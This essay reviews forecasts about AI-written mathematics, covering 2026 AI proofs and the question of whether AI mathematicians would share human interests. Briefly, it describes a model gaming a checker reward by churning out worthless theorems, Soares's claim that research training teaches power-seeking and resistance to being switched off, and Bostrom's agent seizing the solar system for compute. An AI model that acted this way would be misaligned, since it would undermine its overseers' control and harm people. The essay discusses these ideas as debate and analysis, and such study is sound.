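These manuscripts come much closer than the Axiom papers to what the 30% forecast describes, because the model also wrote the text. They have not been published in a journal, but two months is a short time for a mathematics journal to review a paper. Torres (2026), in *No. 031*, describes a public repository, announced by the mathematician Terence Tao, where specialists are fixing the manuscripts' unclear proofs and incomplete citations. These fixes make the papers more publishable, but the more people rewrite a manuscript, the less their changes count as "minor human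 editing".

The forecast also requires the proof to be correct, not just the theorem to be true. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI system for checking papers, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions survived revision.

Another AI-assisted paper in the same study, on a conjecture by the mathematician Joel Kamnitzer, needed more repair. GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof, the coding agent Codex reviewed it, and OSVerify then found a major error. After GPT-6 Pro repaired the draft, three more AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVerify found another error that broke the proof. A published AI proof that a computer has fully checked, like the one of Fel's conjecture, is therefore much safer evidence for the forecast than one that only other models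 have reviewed.

### Topics that an AI chose

On a literal reading, the 95% forecast may have come true before cohenmacaulay made it. In 1999 the *Journal of Integer Sequences* published *Refactorable Numbers* by Simon Colton, about a concept that came from HR, a program that forms definitions and conjectures. A number is refactorable if it is divisible by the number of its divisors. For example, 8 is refactorable because it has four divisors (1, 2, 4 and 8). Colton supplied the proofs, and two mathematicians had already studied the same numbers in 1990 under another name. cohenmacaulay presumably had newer systems in mind, so a fair test needs a paper from after 2022.

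No such paper is known as of December 2026. The nearest case in mathematics is a paper on the Collatz conjecture, which says that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1 always leads to 1. Lech Mazur had proved that a positive proportion of starting values reach 1 quickly. People asked AxiomProver to formalise and improve this work, and according to Axiom Math, it developed a sharper version on its own. The AI therefore had some influence on what to prove, but people chose the topic and the AI did much of the proving, so the paper fails both conditions of the forecast.

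Outside pure mathematics, *Quo Vadis?* describes the AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana that generates its own ideas, runs computational experiments and writes complete manuscripts. Some of these manuscripts passed peer review at a machine-learning workshop. Workshops are much easier to get into than mathematics journals, but the system did go from idea to accepted paper.

*A new type of paper mill* (Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) still treated the mathematical version as a future possibility in October 2026. In this scenario, someone trains one program to recognise important questions, has it produce them in bulk, and passes them to other programs, which solve a small percentage. Dolores-Cuenca worries that paper mills, groups that sell fake research papers, could work this way. These groups would be unlikely to disclose that an AI had picked the question. Even honest authors may not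 mention where an idea came from, so a journal could already have published a paper that meets the 95% forecast without outsiders knowing.

The probabilities imply that AI-chosen topics would come first, with AI-written proofs possibly much later. So far, the proofs have come first. One likely reason is that programs such as Lean can check whether a proof is correct, and developers can train models on the results. There is no comparable check for whether a question is worth a paper. The author had good reason to expect topics to come first in 2022, when ChatGPT could suggest a definition but could not reliably check an example of it.

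People have also mostly asked for proofs. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), OpenAI presented results on long-standing open problems, which it also uses to evaluate its models. Outsiders can easily recognise success on such problems. Some mathematicians also want to keep choosing topics themselves. Torres summarises a group of geometers' advice to doctoral students and their supervisors that researchers should keep authority over which questions matter. The lack of AI-chosen topics may therefore reflect what people asked for more than what models can do.

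The 95% forecast is still likely to come true, because one paper would be enough. A mathematician could ask a current model for a topic, prove the theorems by hand and submit the result to a suitable journal. The main risk is that few people now have a reason to divide the work this way.

### A wholly AI-written paper

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. This decades-old problem concerns operators, which are linear maps from a space to itself. A rotation of three-dimensional space, for example, maps the line along its axis to itself. The problem is whether every bounded operator on a separable infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the standard case, maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero subspace and the whole space. Claude's paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator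 with no such subspace. According to the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

The result is correct and original, and an AI signed the paper. But people had posed the question long before, and three days after the paper's release no journal had published it. In November, Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge had obtained a proof of the hypothesis with Anthropic's models. That proof also answers a question people had already posed, in 1859, and has not been published in a journal. The forecast that was given a probability under 1% is therefore still unmet. With at least three years left, that probability now looks much too low, since models have already shown the ability that seemed furthest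 away in 2022.

Journals' rules could still slow the listing of AI tools as authors. The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance many journals follow, has held since 2023 that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. Practice is looser outside journals. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) cites a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when polynomial maps have polynomial inverses, and lists Alpöge and Claude Fable 5 as its authors.

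A ban on AI authors does not make the forecast impossible, because the forecast is about who wrote the paper, not whose name is on it. A person could submit an AI-written paper, disclose this and take responsibility for it. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, describes the norm that authors should understand a paper's argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. The person submitting the paper would have to meet this norm, which is a lot to ask for a long AI-written proof but realistic for a five-page paper.

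Disclosure matters for all three forecasts because without it nobody can tell who did what. Trombetti (2026) points out in *ProofForum* that even when an AI generated all of the text, a person may have chosen the problem, written hundreds of prompts, guided the search and selected the final argument. Kretschmer (2026) argues in *On AI Disclosures* that journals and conferences urgently need to require detailed statements of how authors used AI. In late October Torres found no consensus among mathematicians on either credit or disclosure.

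### Scoring the forecasts

One can score a forecast by how surprising its outcome was, measured in bits. If the forecaster gave probability p to what happened, the surprise is −log2(p), and a lower total is better. A fair coin landing heads is 1 bit of surprise, and two heads in a row are 2 bits.

| Forecast | Bits if it happens | Bits if it does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-chosen topic, 95% | 0.07 | 4.32 |
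| AI-written proof, 30% | 1.74 | 0.51 |
| Wholly AI-written paper, scored as 1% | 6.64 | 0.01 |

The author gave the last event a probability of less than 1%, so its surprisal if it happens is more than 6.64 bits. At 0.5%, for example, it would be 7.64 bits.

The author's probabilities do best if only the AI-chosen topic appears by 2030, for a total of 0.60 bits. If nothing changed before the deadline and the published AI proof of Fel's conjecture counted as a success, the total would be 6.07 bits. Most of that would come from the missing AI-chosen topic. The proof would add only 1.74 bits, because the author gave that forecast a 30% chance. Assigning 50% to every forecast would give a total of 3 bits whatever happened.

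The worst outcome for the author, totalling 12.70 bits or more, would be for journals to publish wholly AI-written papers while nobody publishes the mixed kind, which the author thought almost certain to appear. A single paper with an AI-chosen topic and human proofs would cut that total by 4.25 bits.

### How other writers used the essay

A LessWrong reviewer thought it was too early to tell whether the essay was right, but called its claim a "crux", meaning a question whose answer would change people's minds about a larger disagreement. The reviewer did not say which disagreement, and added only that Terence Tao seemed to have found some use for the latest language models.

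Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of AI, linked to the essay in March 2023. *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (Karnofsky 2023) describes his dispute with Soares about using AI to research AI safety. Soares thought that training an AI to make important research advances would, by default, also teach it to seek things like power and protection from being switched off. He thought it would learn this before it learned to reliably avoid obviously unacceptable actions. Karnofsky considered this possible but much less likely than Soares did, and tried to name evidence that should change Soares's mind.

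The evidence would be an AI that did really useful safety research even though developers had trained it by roughly the methods of the time and it still seemed silly in many important ways. At a minimum, Karnofsky wanted an AI to be the top contributor to a paper about as impressive as the weaker ones on a list of well-known safety research. The contribution required was "maybe roughly comparable to here". The link to the essay is most likely on the word "here", because the post is discussing an AI's share in a paper at that point, and ChatGPT's share in the n-cohesive definition is a natural example.

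By that measure, AxiomProver has been the top contributor to published mathematics, since it supplied the whole argument for Fel's conjecture. Karnofsky's test also required safety research that showed real engagement with the problem and did not seem to come from "a weird trick", so a theorem about semigroups cannot settle the dispute with Soares. Karnofsky said it would count against his own view if AIs were fairly often lead authors of work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature* while no comparable safety research appeared.

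## Whether an AI mathematician would share human interests

In the last part of *Bad at Arithmetic, Promising at Math*, cohenmacaulay looks beyond the forecasts for 2030 and asks what AI mathematicians would work on if people left the choice to them. The starting point is a definition of mathematics as the study of statements in a formal system that are "true and interesting". cohenmacaulay sorts the mathematical software of 2022 into three groups:

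- Automated theorem provers produced true statements, but they worked so close to the axioms that people found it hard to get interesting ones out of them.
- Calculating programs, from pocket calculators to computer algebra systems, were very fast but had no ideas. cohenmacaulay compares them to a power drill rather than a builder.
- Conversational models such as ChatGPT produced statements that sounded interesting, especially to non-experts, but were often false.

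The author thought joining all three into an "artificial mathematician" would be incredibly difficult, though not impossible. AxiomProver already combines much of what the author had in mind.

### The thought experiment

In cohenmacaulay's story, people connect an artificial mathematician to the world's most powerful supercomputer, give it mathematical texts going back to Euclid, and ask for truth and beauty. They hope for a proof of something like the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture with consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. After months of computing, the machine releases a paper thousands of pages long about "tau-oid Quasitowers", which it defined using other objects it had also defined. Experts find the ideas sound where they can follow them, and take the longest calculations on trust. A human mathematician would be proud of such work, except that it contains no object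 or problem that any person cares about.

The essay imagines more machines publishing more papers, with conjectures named after the serial numbers of earlier machines. The invented papers are dated from January 2045 to November 2047. Eventually the machines might replace ZFC with their own formal language, and human set theory could then no longer express their theorems.

The argument behind the story is that a theorem's interest does not follow from the axioms or from its difficulty. ZFC has infinitely many theorems, but only finitely many proofs have fewer than, say, a billion symbols, so all but finitely many theorems need proofs at least that long. Almost none of those theorems would interest anyone.

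Interest must therefore come from people, and cohenmacaulay finds no simple account of it. Few mathematicians expect most of pure mathematics to help physics. The author mentions cultural trends, a taste for problems that are easy to understand and hard to solve, and status, which the author thinks matters more than people like to admit. For a machine, "interesting" might only mean whatever triggers the rewards it learned in training. Such a machine might spend no time on the Riemann hypothesis even if it could not prove it. cohenmacaulay calls getting it to produce work that people find important "mathematical alignment". The author considers this much less urgent than aligning AI with ethical values, but notes that people tend to find mathematics simpler to think about.

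The argument shows that a mismatch is possible, but not that it is likely. The machine in the story descends from ChatGPT, whose behavior suggested that it would share human interests. When the author asked it for a new idea in ring theory, it kept returning to textbook topics until asked for something fictional. A model trained to continue human writing picks up human topics along with the language.

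The story becomes more plausible if developers then reward the model for every new theorem that a checker accepts, because inventing definitions would be the easiest way to earn reward. For example, Z/2^(n+1) is n-cohesive but not (n+1)-cohesive, because it has exactly 2^n invertible elements. Each positive integer n gives a new but worthless theorem.

### Throwing unwanted theorems away

In the comments, gwern argued that getting an AI mathematician to share human interests would be about as hard as aligning an image generator. If a theorem-proving model produces something dull, the user deletes it and tries again, wasting only some electricity. Mistakes by an autonomous agent are harder to discard, so gwern saw little connection between this problem and AI alignment in general.

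gwern also thought that developers could train a model towards human interests. They could check whether a new theorem shortens the proofs of theorems people already care about, or whether models trained on it write better proofs. They would reward theorems that pass and penalise irrelevant tangents. gwern made one exception, for self-improving systems that might do mathematics to make themselves more powerful.

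A well-known scenario supports gwern's distinction by showing that a system can share people's mathematical interests and still be unsafe. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, recalls that in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, an agent asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware to do it. Bostrom's agent is catastrophic even though it works on exactly the problem people gave it, while cohenmacaulay's machine does not work on its assigned problem and wastes only computing time.

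Practice also gives some support to measuring usefulness by shorter proofs. According to the abstract of a talk at the Fields Institute, a mathematics research centre in Toronto, formalising mathematics benefits greatly from abstraction (Fields Institute's *Abstract Formalities*). A good abstract definition lets one proof serve many cases, which saves a countable number of lines.

### Easy to understand, hard to prove

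Another commenter guessed that interesting statements are easy to understand but hard to prove, such as Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is greater than 2. The commenter thought a statement was more impressive still if it settled many seemingly unrelated questions, even if it was hard to understand. The theorems in cohenmacaulay's story are hard to prove and hard to understand, so people are unlikely to find a use for them. But if an AI used one to answer a question people cared about, they would want to know how it worked.

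A claim about one very distant digit of π is easy to understand and could take an enormous calculation to prove, but hardly anyone cares which digit it is. A better guide to whether a claim is interesting is how useful it is for answering many other questions. Classifying the n-cohesive ideals of the integers took only a short exercise, and no other question is known to depend on them. The Riemann hypothesis is hard to prove, and according to Williams, hundreds of papers and books are about what follows if it is true.

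### The theory behind Fermat's Last Theorem

cohenmacaulay largely agreed with this commenter but thought the idea would be hard to use in training. Suppose that Fermat has just died, and that people have advanced AI but none of the later algebra. They set their systems to work on his theorem. Most of the systems try factoring tricks and remainders, as Fermat's contemporaries would. One drifts into "primary decomposition" and "Krull dimension", and another into "cohesive rings" and "entwineable bundles". Primary decomposition later became part of the theory behind Andrew Wiles's proof, but nothing visible at the time would tell the trainers which system to reward. In practice they would have to judge much smaller steps, with even less to go on.

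Primary decomposition expresses an ideal as the overlap of simpler ones. In the integers, (12) is the overlap of (4) and (3), because a number is a multiple of 12 exactly when it is a multiple of both 4 and 3. The method extends prime factorisation to many rings where elements can factor in more than one way. For example, among the numbers a + b√−5, where a and b are integers, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5).

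Some attempts to prove Fermat's Last Theorem had failed because they wrongly assumed unique factorisation, as Gabriel Lamé's did in 1847. Ernst Kummer's way of repairing such failures grew into the theory of ideals, and Emanuel Lasker (1905) and Emmy Noether (1921) later developed primary decomposition. cohenmacaulay puts the idea more than a century before the proof. The gap between Lasker's work and the publication of Wiles's proof in 1995 was 90 years, but this hardly weakens the point that nobody in that time could have shown that primary decomposition shortened the path to Fermat's theorem. cohenmacaulay also worried that a persuasive mathematician seeking a grant could tell an equally good story about a useless theory.

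The example is a serious problem for gwern's test only if Fermat's theorem is the sole target. Primary decomposition was useful in geometry much sooner. The equation xy = 0 describes two crossing lines, x = 0 and y = 0, and primary decomposition finds these lines by writing the ideal (xy) as the intersection of (x) and (y). Trainers with problems from several fields would have had a reason to reward the idea early. cohenmacaulay also chose the example with hindsight. Theories that led nowhere are mostly forgotten, so it is hard to know how often a mathematician's vague sense of importance turns out to be right.

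Elsewhere in the thread, gwern conceded that teaching a model what to explore would not be easy, but suggested a method:

1. Give each of many computers a random set of axioms and a distant theorem to reach.
2. Make random changes to a language model on each computer, and let it search for a proof for a fixed time.
3. Keep the models that succeed, and repeat.

As evidence that such training can work, gwern cited VeLO, a program that learned to train other neural networks. After about 4,000 chip-months of training, it trained a small language model more than three times as fast as a standard method did.

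But VeLO's developers could tell by the end of a training run whether it had worked. gwern's method would also reward only detours that prove useful within the time limit, so it could miss an idea that becomes useful only much later. Random targets would teach a model to search well, but people would have to choose the targets to give it a preference for human topics.

### Venkatesh's AlephZero

A commenter also linked to an essay by Fields medalist Akshay Venkatesh about an imagined AI called AlephZero. According to the Fields Institute abstract, Venkatesh considers how AlephZero would affect the mathematical community, particularly its social fabric. cohenmacaulay had asked whether machines would adopt people's interests, but machines could also change those interests.

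In *Human mathematics in the age of reasoning machines*, Venkatesh (2025) expects mechanical reasoning to change what mathematics is as well as how people do it, and speculates that mathematical concepts could be drastically rewritten, as has happened before. If so, some machine-made definitions could become ordinary ones, and a model trained on today's interests would be trained on interests that are still changing.

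DeDeo (2024), in *AlephZero and Mathematical Experience*, links the value of a mathematical claim to the experience of getting stuck and then breaking through. A machine that delivers the proof immediately removes much of that experience. DeDeo also imagines a new kind of experience, "glitching", a game-like search for strange consequences of our definitions. People might enjoy some of the exploration that looked pointless in cohenmacaulay's story.

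### The Riemann hypothesis in November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. In cohenmacaulay's story, people are still waiting for a proof in 2045.

A human chose the problem. Alpöge had hoped since student days to work on the Riemann hypothesis. By Alpöge's account, the plan was to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and Alpöge steered the work to the corresponding situation for the hypothesis. Claude then took the lead. For a sum over the whole numbers up to X, it suggested a chain of √X theta lifts, or 1,000 when X is a million. Each theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another. A timeline that Claude compiled begins on 6 October, about six weeks before the release.

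An earlier result involved more choice by the AI. In August, an Anthropic employee asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed but improved a bound on a related problem, which the company describes as an unintended by-product. It also offered to write up the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said this showed that AI could do "interesting mathematical research" and not only solve problems people give it, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). But the result was still closely related to a problem that a person had chosen.

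| Case | What people chose | What the AI chose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | The problem and the overall plan | Many of the steps |
| Improved bound, August 2026 | The Riemann hypothesis as the target | A related result |
| n-cohesive rings, 2022 | Ring theory, and the demand for something new | The definition |
| cohenmacaulay's story | "Truth and beauty" | Everything else |

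In everyday use, people also choose what the AI works on. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) describes using language models widely in research, including to finally pursue ideas from years of notes that had looked interesting. Idrissi gives a promising argument to two or three other models to find its faults, then reads it critically. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts also came from problems supplied to the model. Because telling an AI what to work on has been so effective, there is little evidence about what a strong one would choose for itself.

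### Correct proofs that are hard to read

Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports four computer checks, all without errors, including one by an independently written checker. With Lean, nobody has to take a machine's long calculations on trust the way the experts in cohenmacaulay's story had to.

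Alpöge released no paper explaining the proof in ordinary language. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof was 60,000 pages long and that a remark about a version of more than 250,000 pages was a joke.

On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, along with a more readable version of 300,000 lines. The shorter version is less than 1/200 the length of the original proof. This complicates gwern's test, because a theorem that seems to save a million lines in one machine-written proof may save nothing after the next rewrite.

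Shorter code is still not an explanation. Rubinstein has also drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. The 22 November version reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical terms but does not fully prove any of them.

Mathematicians value the Riemann hypothesis partly for what a proof might teach them. Williams quotes Terence Tao, who said in March that a proof would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Williams reports that Alpöge's proof is too long and rough for anyone to say yet whether it contains either. cohenmacaulay worried that machines would pick the wrong topics, but the topics in 2026 have mostly been the right ones, and the complaints are about how little people can learn from the proofs.

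De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, even define a proof as something people can share and understand, which rules out these AI results. Their complaint is convincing as a point about value, but Lean's checks establish that the Riemann hypothesis is true, however one defines a proof. In August Alpöge announced, with a paper of nearly 100 pages written using Claude, that one can describe the six-dimensional sphere consistently with complex coordinates. The Stanford geometer Mohammed Abouzaid made a similar complaint about that paper, calling it "so poorly written", according to Quanta Magazine. In another Quanta article, *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Venkatesh warns that mathematicians could lose their direct experience of understanding because of AI.

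Zibrowius (2026), in *Disgusted by AI?*, calls the idea that mathematics used to be about shared understanding and beauty a "feel-good fairy-tale". Zibrowius argues that mathematicians have always valued the first proof of an open problem above a nicer proof or a good exposition, and that AI companies have only taken this culture to its extreme. This fits cohenmacaulay's remark about status. If Zibrowius is right, a system aimed at famous open problems matches what mathematicians reward, even if many of them would prefer something else. Anyone aligning such a system would first have to decide whether to train it for what mathematicians reward or for what they would prefer.

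gwern's comparison with image generators also leaves out a cost. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, recalls announcing a theorem on a conference slide without writing out the proof, in the hope that a younger mathematician would. Bessis later concluded that claiming the result had destroyed anyone's incentive to write it up. A correct but unreadable AI proof could do the same. A user can delete a dull theorem, but once a computer has checked the proof of a known conjecture, the person who later finds a readable proof may get little credit.

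The Riemann hypothesis is famous enough to avoid this. Sernau and Rubinstein set to work within days, and mathematicians are also studying a rival draft proof of about 900 pages that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. Minor results among the 722 manuscripts are much less likely to attract such effort.
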